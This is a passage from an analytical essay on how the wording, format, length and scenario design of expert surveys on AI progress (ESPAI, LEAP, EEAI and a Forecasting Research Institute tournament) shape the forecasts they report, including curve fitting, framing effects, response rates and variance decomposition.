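F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

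where k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it end at 100%. For each respondent, the researchers choose the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the three answers:

Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))²

They then average everyone's curves at each year and find where the average crosses 50%.

For example, someone might give the median fixed-probability answers for every task: 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points.

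The median fixed-year answers for every occupation were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 also fits these closely, giving 0.5%, 2% and 10%. But it doesn't reach 50% until about 158 years out, in 2181. The respondent gave no probability for any date after 2073, so more than a century of this forecast comes from the shape of the curve.

The fitted curve also has to reach 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues point out that some respondents may believe the event might never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that machines will never be able to do every job has no 50% date, but the curve still assigns them one.

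Adamczewski found other faults in the method. The gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two answers exactly but usually not three. When it can't match all three, minimising squared error often produces a curve that fits two and misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to roughly one in several thousand.

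These faults had little effect on the combined result. Adamczewski tried a different measure of fit and more flexible curves that pass through all three answers, and the overall forecast hardly moved. Most of the original fits had been acceptable. The choice of curve therefore can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, although it affects how wide the gap looks at late dates. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the dates for tasks and occupations are 2031 and 2051 at 20%, 2047 and 2110 at 50%, and 2110 and 2843 at 80%. The 2843 date is very weak evidence of what anyone expects that far ahead.

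An average can also hide disagreement between respondents. Adamczewski found that the answers about occupations for the years 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, near 0% and near 100%. A 50% date early in the next century comes from averaging these two groups, and few respondents may believe that the probability is close to 50% at that date.

### One headline date or two

Adamczewski argues that the organisers should combine the task and occupation answers into a single forecast, because one event practically implies the other, making the two questions versions of the same question. The organisers already combine the fixed-year and fixed-probability forms, which also produce very different answers, so treating tasks and occupations differently would be inconsistent.

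When a report gives two dates, readers can pick the one they like. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six of the seven gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

The combined forecast, which weights both questions equally and uses medians instead of averages, gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates together and showing how much people disagree. The middle half of respondents' estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

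Combining the dates is better than quoting 2047 alone, but the combined date answers a question nobody was asked, and it depends on which versions the organisers included. A third version, such as one about 90% of tasks, would change it again. If respondents picture different futures when they read "task" and "occupation", the average combines forecasts of two different events. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in the idea and concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here. Someone with room for two numbers should probably give both dates and explain the difference in wording.

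The switch to medians also affects the dates. The combined 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the 80% date for either question under the original method (2110 and 2843). Combining two sets of answers with the same method would normally give a date between the two.

### Percentages, odds and very small chances

The largest wording effect in this field appeared in a survey of the public about human extinction. The survey was published in the full report on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, but was separate from the tournament itself, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks of various catastrophes. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the report in 2023.

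When members of the public gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of other probabilities, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second.

The number format and the examples changed at the same time, so we can't tell which one mattered. The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median answer was slightly below the probability of the rarest example, which looks like anchoring. But people may also use percentages and odds differently. One commenter on the announcement said that percentages usually describe events like election wins, with chances between 5% and 95%, whereas "1 in a million" makes people think of lotteries. Someone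 who means "possible, but very unlikely" might write 5% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other. Another commenter suggested separating the two causes by giving the same examples as percentages, or by using odds with more ordinary examples.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to experts. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought it affected them less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' tournament answers support this to some extent. Their median was 0.01% for extinction through engineered diseases and 0.074% for extinction through nuclear war, so they didn't feel restricted to whole percentages. A critic replied that even if the effect were a thousand times weaker among experts, it would still change their estimates several hundredfold.

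Bouchard cited the experiment as proof that wording can strongly bias answers. Murphy objected that the result reflects a measurement problem in forecasting very small probabilities, not framing, which is mainly about how one phrases a question. Murphy agreed that framing matters in surveys, and said that LEAP was running its own tests of it and would publish more about them.

The drop from 5% to almost nothing is only five percentage points, but it looks large as a ratio because ratios can become very large near zero. The ratio matters to someone who wants to know whether extinction is a serious risk or a negligible one. For someone who wants to know whether rapid AI progress has a 15% or a 20% chance, a five-point shift would matter, but no more than the other effects discussed so far.

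This problem matters for ESPAI, because its median respondent puts the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives several reasons to think respondents meant that figure. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if they meant it while those who answered 5% meant something tiny. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers.

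These are good arguments against the idea that people have a tiny number in mind and write it down wrongly. They are weaker if people have no particular number in mind until they have to enter one, as the public survey suggests, at least for non-experts. AI Impacts also rightly notes that the effect has been found only once, and that the much lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones.

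### A label can raise a probability

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute sent participants a follow-up survey, and Hadshar's post gives the results. Two of the questions were about the same kind of event. One asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which the world economy in some year is at least 15% larger than in the best previous year. The other asked whether such growth would occur by 2100, without mentioning transformative AI. The table gives the medians, with the number of respondents in parentheses.

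| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts (23) | 15% | 5% |

The second column should have the higher numbers, because it allows 30 more years and, by the definitions, any growth that counts for the first question by 2070 also counts for the second. But in all three groups the first probability was higher. Among the domain experts it was three times the second, though with only 23 of them the exact size of that difference means little. The most obvious explanation is that the label "transformative AI" suggests how such growth might come about, just as the invasion of Poland gave Tversky and Kahneman's analysts a reason for a break in diplomatic relations. Respondents may also have answered based on the name and paid little attention to the definition.

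Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) caused similar confusion. In the tournament, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Among superforecasters who also filled in the follow-up survey, the median was 21% by 2050. The follow-up survey defined AGI instead as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and the superforecasters' median was 13% by 2070. The two medians may be consistent, because the second definition is stricter. But a reader who saw only "AGI, 21% by 2050" and "AGI, 13% by 2070" would think they contradicted each other, since the same event can't be less likely by 2070 than by 2050.

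The follow-up survey had no rewards for accuracy and no discussion between participants, which might have made people careless. The superforecasters' answers to a repeated question suggest that this had little effect on them. They put the probability of rapid economic growth by 2100 at 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up.

### Criticism of ESPAI's questions, and the defence

Some critics think ESPAI has a more basic problem than its wording. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that its organisers wrongly treat AI researchers as having special insight into the future. In their view, asking researchers for the probability of human extinction hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

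They ran their own survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the researchers who answered it mentioned existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (about 11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

This result is compatible with ESPAI's. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. The question allowed only one main worry, and the team put worries about alignment and control, which made up another 4%, in a separate category. The comparison does show that a survey's format influences which concerns seem most common in a profession. Researchers asked about extinction have to give it some number, but they may never think of it when filling in an empty box.

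The complaint about hidden disagreement is partly right. Adamczewski's analysis shows that ESPAI's data contain an enormous range of answers, but most people hear only the median. Better reporting would fix that without anyone having to stop asking for probabilities.

AI Impacts defends its methods by comparing them with those of an earlier version of O'Donovan's study. AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders and kept the invitation vague about the topic, and 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took part. It puts the response rate for O'Donovan's survey at 4%, which matches the 4,260 analysed responses out of 99,516 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey. Before its own survey, AI Impacts also had test respondents think aloud as they answered, to find out how they understood the questions.

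The main defence of the survey's wording is that it asks about extinction in several ways. In 2023, the median answers to four versions of the question were 5%, 5%, 10% and 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI, so the figure doesn't depend on worried specialists taking part.

Using four versions is much better than relying on a single question, but all four asked for a percentage, so they test the phrasing and not the number format, which is what changed the answers in the public survey. The median of 10% is also a little suspicious. It came from the version about humans being unable to control AI, which is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, while the broader version about AI advances in general got 5%. Different people answered the two versions, but the medians look like another case of a more specific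 scenario seeming more likely.

AI Impacts acknowledges that experts' forecasts are often inconsistent between versions, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon", so the figures here stop at 2023.

### What applies to a choice between three scenarios

The scenario questions in LEAP and EEAI are in effect fixed-year questions, because the date is always the end of 2030. In ESPAI, this form led to later forecasts. The economists, who gave rapid progress 14%, will therefore probably look more sceptical than people who were asked "In what year will there be a 50% chance?", even if both groups believe the same thing. The difference could be considerable, since ESPAI's fixed-year respondents gave every task a median probability of 30% at 20 years, while those asked for a year reached 50%.

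The scenario descriptions also present some changes in terms of tasks and others in terms of occupations. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of certain freelance software jobs, which sounds like a list of tasks. In the moderate scenario, a company can replace nearly its whole customer service team, which sounds like the end of an occupation. If respondents find statements about occupations much harder to believe, a designer could make the moderate scenario seem more distant just by describing more of it in terms of occupations.

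ESPAI's ten-year horizon is the closest comparison for a question about 2030, and a better guide to the size of this effect than the 69-year gap, which measures years at the 50% point. At ten years, the average probability was 18.3% when the question asked about every task and 6.0% when it asked about every occupation. A 12-point difference would be large for a scenario at 14%. The effect on a scenario question is probably smaller, because each description mixes both kinds of statement and, under the best-match rule, no single sentence decides the outcome.

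Labels could also affect the answers. "Rapid progress" is a more neutral name than "transformative AI", but some people may respond to the word "rapid" and skim the 300 words below it. The direction of this effect is hard to predict, because all three scenarios have labels and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

The curve-fitting problems don't arise here, because nobody has to turn three scenario shares into a forecast for other years. The choice between percentages and odds should also matter little for scenarios that most people put between 10% and 50%. It would matter more if a survey added an extreme option, such as a complete halt in AI progress. A respondent who thinks this has a chance of 1 in 2,000 but is used to whole percentages might enter 0%, which rules the option out, or 1%, which is 20 times too high.

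## What survey length costs and what it limits

Most ways of improving a scenario question make the survey longer. A fourth scenario, a catch-all option or a summary of what AI can already do would each give respondents more to read and think about. In reply to the criticism in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Connacher Murphy argued that a larger set of scenarios covers the possible futures more completely, but also increases the survey burden (the time and effort a survey demands), which "would itself degrade response quality". Murphy also objected for this reason to adding a section on current AI capabilities, which LEAP's team had tried in a test version.

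Murphy was worried about an "explosion of scenarios". If each of the five kinds of ability in the scenarios could progress slowly, moderately or rapidly, independently of the others, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations. At 300 words each, the descriptions would together be as long as a novel. But LEAP's critics had asked only for a scenario with little or no progress.

### How much work the scenarios create

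The EEAI version of the scenario question is about 1,300 words long, and about 900 of those words describe the scenarios. LEAP's version fills about three and a half pages, although Murphy described it as the question in the first survey written with the most emphasis on brevity.

At 250 words a minute, a respondent needs about five minutes just to read such a question. A LEAP survey has five or six questions, so the median expert's 44 minutes come to seven to nine minutes per question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median member of the public spent 29 minutes, or five to six minutes per question. Unless people spent much longer on the scenarios than on the other questions, this left them hardly any time to think and to write the explanation that LEAP also asks for. (They may have thought about it elsewhere, because the timer stopped whenever they left the page.)

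Scenarios create much more work when respondents also have to make conditional forecasts. EEAI respondents gave a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for their unconditional forecast of GDP growth. They also gave all three for the rapid scenario, but only a median for each of the slow and moderate scenarios. That makes eight numbers for 2030 and another eight for 2050.

If respondents give P numbers for each forecast, for S scenarios and D dates, the total for one outcome is

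D × P × (S + 1)

where the 1 stands for the unconditional forecast. Karger and colleagues asked about 15 economic outcomes in this way, including unemployment, wealth inequality and AI's use of electricity. They asked for the extra low and high values for only five of them, and for one outcome they asked about 2030 alone. The table compares their design with some alternatives.

| Design | Numbers for GDP growth | Numbers for all 15 outcomes |
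|---|---|---|
| Medians only, three scenarios | 8 | 116 |
| EEAI's actual design | 16 | 156 |
| EEAI's design plus a median for a fourth scenario | 18 | 185 |
| Three numbers per forecast, three scenarios | 24 | 348 |
| Three numbers per forecast, four scenarios | 30 | 435 |

The survey also had questions about six policies, such as a universal basic income and a tax on computing. Respondents forecast GDP growth and the share of people in the labour force at both dates, with none of the policies in place and with each one on its own. They made each forecast unconditionally and again for the rapid scenario, which adds 56 numbers. Five short-term questions add another 15.

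A respondent who answered everything gave about 230 numbers, not counting the scenario probabilities. At the survey's average of eight hours, that is about two minutes per number, including time to read the questions and explain the answers.

### What long surveys do to answers

When a question takes a lot of mental effort, some people settle for an answer that seems good enough. Krosnick's *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) calls this satisficing. In its mild form, people think of only some of the relevant facts or combine them carelessly. In its severe form, they skip both steps and pick an answer that looks reasonable.

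A mild satisficer might read only the first sentence of each scenario and think about chatbots but not robots. A severe one might enter 33/33/34 or 25/50/25. EEAI respondents could even more easily have copied 30/48/22, the average answers from LEAP's first survey, because the question included them. The economists' averages differ enough from these figures to suggest that most of them didn't. But researchers can't easily identify those who did, because someone who thought about the question for an hour could give the same answer.

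Respondents seem to take more shortcuts as a survey goes on. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, varied the announced length of a web survey and compared answers to earlier and later questions. They expected people to answer later questions faster, skip more of them, write less in text boxes and give more uniform answers in grids. Revilla and Hoehne (2020), summarising this research, report that people did skip more of the questions near the end and wrote shorter answers to open ones. They also cite an experiment in which longer online surveys led to more "don't know" answers. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites several studies that found larger measurement errors in later questions.

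The position of the scenario question could therefore matter. In EEAI's list of questions, the scenarios come near the beginning, after a few multiple-choice questions about AI's effects. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they were probably still fresh when they gave the scenario probabilities, and tiredness would mainly have affected the economic and policy forecasts. In LEAP's first survey, the scenario question was fourth on the list, so respondents may have had less patience left for it, although the survey was much shorter.

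### What long surveys do to participation

Length can also put people off before they start. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a review by the medical research organisation Cochrane, combines 72 trials of postal questionnaires with 84,954 participants. The odds of a reply were 1.58 times as high for shorter questionnaires. If 30% of people answered a long questionnaire, about 40% would answer a short one. The size of the effect varied widely between trials.

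The evidence on online surveys is more mixed. Sandelin cites several studies in which length didn't affect participation if people didn't know it in advance, and others in which fewer people took part when researchers announced a longer survey. Researchers can hardly hide the length of a survey that takes a whole working day.

*Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 Austrian experiment with two versions of the European Social Survey, which people filled in themselves. The researchers expected one version to take about 50 minutes and the other about 35. The shorter version had an only slightly higher response rate, and the mix of respondents and the quality of their answers were similar. Many people can apparently cope with 50 minutes of questions about familiar topics such as politics and family life.

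*Impact of Length or Relevance of Questionnaires on Attrition in Online Trials* also found little effect. Researchers gave trial participants extra questionnaires with 10, 23 or 34 items. The longer questionnaires did not reduce the number of people who completed the follow-up, and the results ruled out a loss of more than about 2%. People were slightly more likely to complete questionnaires about alcohol problems than ones about mental health, probably because the trial concerned alcohol. Respondents may be more willing to answer extra questions if they can see the reason for them.

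Difficulty may matter more than length. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* describes an experiment in which adding 12 questions (about six minutes) to an easy questionnaire had no significant effect on the dropout rate, but adding 12 harder questions to a difficult one led another 6% of people to give up. Forecasting the labour force in 2050 "given rapid progress" is presumably much harder than anything in that experiment.

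Long descriptions can also lead respondents to abandon a survey. *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires* analyses a national online survey that included short fictional cases. Most people who quit did so at the first question, but many others quit at the fictional cases, in the versions with more text. A scenario set is similar in that respondents have to read and remember several hundred words before they can answer.

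### Whether this applies to paid experts

These experiments mostly involved members of the public or patients, who answered fairly simple questions for less than an hour. Experts on AI and economics may tolerate a longer survey, because they are used to long texts and the researchers pay them well, but their time is valuable and the questions are harder.

Response rates in the three AI surveys fall as the surveys get longer:

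| | ESPAI (2023) | LEAP (one survey) | EEAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time | about 15 minutes | 44 minutes | 8 hours |
| Payment to experts | $50 | $167 | $100 an hour |
| Payment per hour at that speed | $200 | $227 | $100 |
| Invited experts who took part | 15% | 7% | 3% |

The LEAP percentage uses Murphy and colleagues' counts of 280 participants out of 4,013 people on their invitation lists, and leaves out experts whom others recommended. The differences between the columns don't show the effect of length alone, because the surveys also covered different subjects, invited different kinds of people and paid different rates. LEAP also asked people to commit to a whole series of surveys.

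Superforecasters were much more patient than the experts. Karger and colleagues invited 54 of them to EEAI, and 38 finished it, although they earned only $60 an hour. In LEAP, superforecasters earn half as much per survey as experts, but the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each, twice as long as the median expert. People who enter forecasting tournaments presumably like making forecasts, so their patience doesn't tell us much about busy economists who have never made one.

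Doctors may be a better comparison for experts. *Shortening a survey and using alternative forms of prenotification* cites earlier research in which physicians' response rates tended to fall once a questionnaire exceeded 1,000 words. EEAI's scenario question alone is longer than that. The same article mentions the theory that a very short survey can put people off because it seems unimportant, so the shortest possible questionnaire might not be ideal for experts either.

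Senior people are especially hard to recruit. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average author contacted, even though the survey was short. In EEAI, 26% of the invited economists had at least 10,000 citations, compared with 10% of those who took part.

Missing respondents distort the results only if their opinions differ from those of the people who answered. In ESPAI, seniority made little difference to one of the most controversial answers. About 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad effects, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations. But nobody can check this way whether people who refused an eight-hour survey would have answered the scenario question differently.

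In the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part in EEAI describes being surprised by how little effect most EEAI participants expected AI to have. The blogger, who gave rapid progress a 49% chance in LEAP's shortened version of the survey, suggests that only the AI company employees who expected the least impact may have been willing to take time away from their work for the survey. EEAI's lists of industry staff had 2,209 entries (including some duplicates), and only 30 people from this group finished the survey.

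This is plausible, since someone who believes that the next two years will decide the future of AI may not want to spend time on a survey. But strong beliefs could also make people more willing to take part. People with ties to Effective Altruism, for example, were overrepresented on LEAP's panel. A long survey probably selects for people who find the subject important and have time to spare, and it is hard to say whether they expect faster or slower progress than their colleagues.

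The blogger also thought that participants had relied too heavily on the most obvious historical figures. The form showed past data for the economic outcomes, and each group's median forecast of GDP growth for 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5%, close to the recent figure of 2.4%. These forecasts are weak evidence of satisficing. Tired people might well copy a number from the graph, but economists also gave substantive reasons for expecting little change, such as the time companies need to reorganise around a new technology.

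### Ways to reduce the burden

The most obvious remedy is to shorten the scenario descriptions. Karger and colleagues summarise their three scenarios for readers of the paper in about 170 words, less than a fifth of the full length. A respondent could read this summary in under a minute.

But the summary leaves out details that could change an answer, such as the slow scenario's limits on AI discoveries and on what its kitchen robot can do without help. The summary of the moderate scenario mentions rapid advances in solar cells, but not that these are "improvements rather than revolutions". Respondents would have to fill in such gaps themselves, and their guesses would differ.

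A designer could save reading time without losing the thresholds by putting them in a table, with one row per ability and one column per scenario. Respondents could then compare the robots in the "slow" and "moderate" scenarios directly, instead of looking for them in separate blocks of text. They might skip rows that don't interest them, but people who skim long paragraphs skip details too.

Another solution is to give each respondent only some of the questions, chosen at random. ESPAI asked about 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, but each person got only four. With three numbers per task, a respondent gave 12 numbers instead of 117. According to AI Impacts, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

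The price is precision. The 2,778 participants produced only about 250 estimates for each task. This is still plenty, but a survey of 69 economists has much less room. The typical chance error of an average (its standard error) is

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, and n is the number of people. With a spread of 20 percentage points, the error is 2.4 points for 69 economists. If each question goes to a quarter of them, or 17 people, the error doubles to 4.8. Two groups of 17 would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

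Random allocation also makes it harder to compare one person's answers with each other. If one economist gives the scenario probabilities and another forecasts growth in each scenario, researchers can't check whether either of them is consistent. EEAI could have avoided this by asking everyone for the scenario probabilities and for all the forecasts on a random five of the 15 outcomes. Each economist would have given about 52 numbers instead of 156, but only about 23 economists would have forecast each outcome.

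LEAP instead spreads its questions over time. Twelve surveys of 44 minutes add up to almost nine hours a year, slightly more than EEAI took, but panellists never have to set aside a whole day. Murphy and colleagues also provide background information and past data with the questions, so respondents don't have to look these up, though this gives them more to read.

The number of experts who completed a LEAP survey fell by 23% from the first survey to the second and by another 4% from the second to the third, leaving about 74 completed surveys in the third round for every 100 in the first. The second drop was 7% among policy researchers but only 2% among economists, so the mix of the panel can also change. The scenario question was in the first survey, but we can't tell whether anyone left because of it, since panels often lose people after the first round.

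If conditional forecasts were spread out over time, a panellist who gave the scenario probabilities in June and growth forecasts in September might have changed their mind about AI in between. They would also have to reread the scenarios each time or work from memory.

Organisers can also pay people more. Before the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts offered payment to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and none to another 1,003. After comparing the response rates, it decided to pay everyone. The payments cost roughly $100,000 for 2,778 responses. If the 147 experts who finished EEAI averaged eight hours each, their fees came to about $118,000. So for a similar amount of money, organisers can get a few minutes from thousands of researchers or a day from fewer than 150. A large sample is better for comparing wordings, while a long survey shows more of how each expert thinks.

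A flat fee, as in LEAP and ESPAI, rewards people for finishing quickly. EEAI paid its experts for the hours they reported, with a minimum of five hours' pay, so they had less reason to rush, at least until they reached the ten-hour limit. The public received a flat $30, later $40. For eight hours of work, $40 would be $5 an hour, so they had good reason to hurry.

The GDP forecasts are consistent with this. After the team removed forecasts that broke its consistency rule, 64 of the 69 economists remained, but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. But economists know more about GDP, and the team had let experts, but not the public, correct their mistakes, so pay and tiredness may explain only a small part of the difference.

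Finally, designers can ask for full detail only where they need it most. Karger and colleagues collected low and high values for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario but not for the slow and moderate scenarios, which cut the numbers they asked for on GDP growth from 24 to 16. This was sensible, because people are likely to be most uncertain about the economy in a world with very powerful AI. But the survey didn't directly measure how uncertain respondents were about the other two scenarios. A respondent who thought moderate progress might cause either a boom or a financial crisis could give only a median.

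### What nobody seems to have tested

Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment testing how the length of AI scenarios affects the probabilities experts give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys, but reports no such experiment in its discussion of them. Murphy gave no results from LEAP's test of a version with current capabilities.

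Research on other surveys shows that longer questionnaires can reduce participation and make later answers less careful, although some experiments found little or no effect. The claim that an extra AI scenario would make experts' probabilities worse is an inference from this research. Nobody has shown how large the effect would be, or whether it would raise or lower the probability experts give to rapid progress.

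The direction depends on the shortcuts people take. Suppose careful respondents give rapid progress 10% on average, but a fifth of the sample is too tired to think and enters equal shares for the three scenarios. The average rises to

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 33.3% ≈ 14.7%

If the tired respondents put everything on "moderate" instead, the average falls to 8%. Survey burden can therefore bias a result and make it less precise, and a larger sample wouldn't remove the bias.

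Murphy's argument is less convincing for a single extra scenario in LEAP than for a large set. A fourth description of 300 words would take a little over a minute to read, and respondents would have to enter one more number. Even if this took three minutes altogether, the median expert's survey would be only about 7% longer. The extra time seems worthwhile to find out how many experts expect AI progress to stall, though adding the option could affect the other probabilities.

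A fourth scenario in EEAI would have required 29 more conditional medians, which would take about an hour at the survey's average speed of two minutes per number. It would probably have taken less time, because respondents could have adjusted their forecasts for the slow scenario instead of starting again. The team could also have asked only for the probability of the fourth scenario, without any conditional forecasts. But then the conditional forecasts for the other three would no longer cover every possible future, and researchers couldn't fully check them against the unconditional ones.

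## How scenario definitions affect forecasts that depend on them

The law of total probability, which combined the farmer's two harvest forecasts earlier, also applies to EEAI's scenarios. The unconditional mean of a quantity Y is

E(Y) = Σ pᵢ × E(Y | scenario i)

where pᵢ is the probability of scenario i. Karger and colleagues illustrate their analysis with two imaginary forecasters of American GDP growth in 2030:

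| Forecaster | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Unconditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

For A, the sum is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4%. If B adopted A's probability of rapid progress but kept its own views on growth, B's mean would rise to 3.84%, which closes about two thirds of the gap. If B adopted A's views on growth but kept its own 10% probability of rapid progress, its mean would fall slightly, to 2.6%. So A and B disagree mainly about AI progress, and much less about economics.

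The same sum helps to explain a puzzling result in EEAI. The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, but the median economist forecast growth of only 2.5% a year up to 2030, barely above the recent 2.4%. Their median forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate and 3.3% for rapid. If we treat these medians as means, which is only roughly right, we get

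0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The forecasts are therefore consistent. Economists expected AI to improve a lot, but didn't expect moderate progress to add much to growth.

### What economists expected in a rapid scenario

The table gives the economists' median forecasts from EEAI. Growth rates are yearly averages over the five years before the date.

| Outcome | Recent figure | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
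|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

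The changes forecast for the rapid scenario are large, but most have precedents. American economic growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest 10% last held 80% of the wealth in 1939. No group in the survey forecast anything like the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed. Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of chips and energy.

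Small differences in growth still add up to a large difference in the size of the economy. In their summary for the institute, Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in 2050 under the rapid-progress forecasts, 25% more than under the unconditional ones. The median economist's 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%, so many economists weren't confident that rapid progress would raise growth at all.

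Some forecasts hardly depended on the scenario. The median unemployment forecast for 2030 was 5% in the slow and moderate scenarios and 6% in the rapid one. When economists ranked occupations by expected job growth, the differences between their unconditional answers and their answers for the rapid scenario were too small to distinguish from chance.

One of the study's best-known figures depends on how the slow scenario is defined. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario by 2050. They subtract the share of adults in the labour force in the rapid scenario (55.0%) from the share in the slow one (59.2%) and multiply the difference of 4.2 points by some 270 million adults. That gives about 11 million, which they round down. The calculation assumes that AI has no effect on the size of the labour force in the slow scenario. But AI in that scenario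 can do half of all one-day freelance programming jobs. If such AI also pushes people out of work, 10 million is too low. A scenario in which AI stagnates would have been a better baseline.

The team also warns that worlds with rapid AI progress may differ from the others in ways that AI didn't cause. For example, a long period of peace could help both AI and the economy. Conditional forecasts include these differences, so subtracting one scenario's forecast from another's doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

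The 55.0% also depends on the weights the team gave economists to correct for who took part. Without the weights, the median forecast for the labour force in 2050 under the rapid scenario was 58.0%. The weights lowered the equivalent forecast for growth from 4.0% to 3.5%.

### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

With real respondents, we can't swap beliefs one pair at a time. Karger and colleagues instead split up the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we pick forecaster A or B at random, pick a scenario using that person's probabilities, and pick a growth rate from their forecast for that scenario. If we repeat this many times, the growth rates will vary for several reasons, and the method measures how much each one contributes to the variance.

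The pooled probability of rapid progress is 25%, the average of 40% and 10%. When "rapid" comes up, the forecaster is four times as likely to be A as B, so the pooled mean for rapid progress is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The mean for the alternative is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The variance between scenarios is

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² ≈ 5.39

Disagreement between A and B contributes 0.15² × 5.36² ≈ 0.65 of this, because each is 15 percentage points away from the average probability of 25%. The other 4.74 comes from A's and B's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

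The rest of the variance lies within scenarios. Both forecasters have a standard deviation of 0.9 points for growth under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise, which contributes 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² ≈ 0.47. Their different means within each scenario add 0.19. The total is 6.05, of which 89% lies between scenarios. The economists in EEAI produced a very different pattern for growth in 2030:

| Source of variance | A and B | EEAI economists |
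|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the probability of the scenarios | 11% | 0.3% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |

Karger and colleagues conclude from the 0.3% and the 16.1% that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, not about how soon it will arrive. The pattern was the same for the other outcomes they analysed. Disagreement about probabilities accounted for at most 0.5% of the variance among economists, while disagreement within scenarios accounted for 7% to 40%. The AI experts' answers were similar, and the corresponding shares for growth in 2030 were 0.5% and 14.3%.

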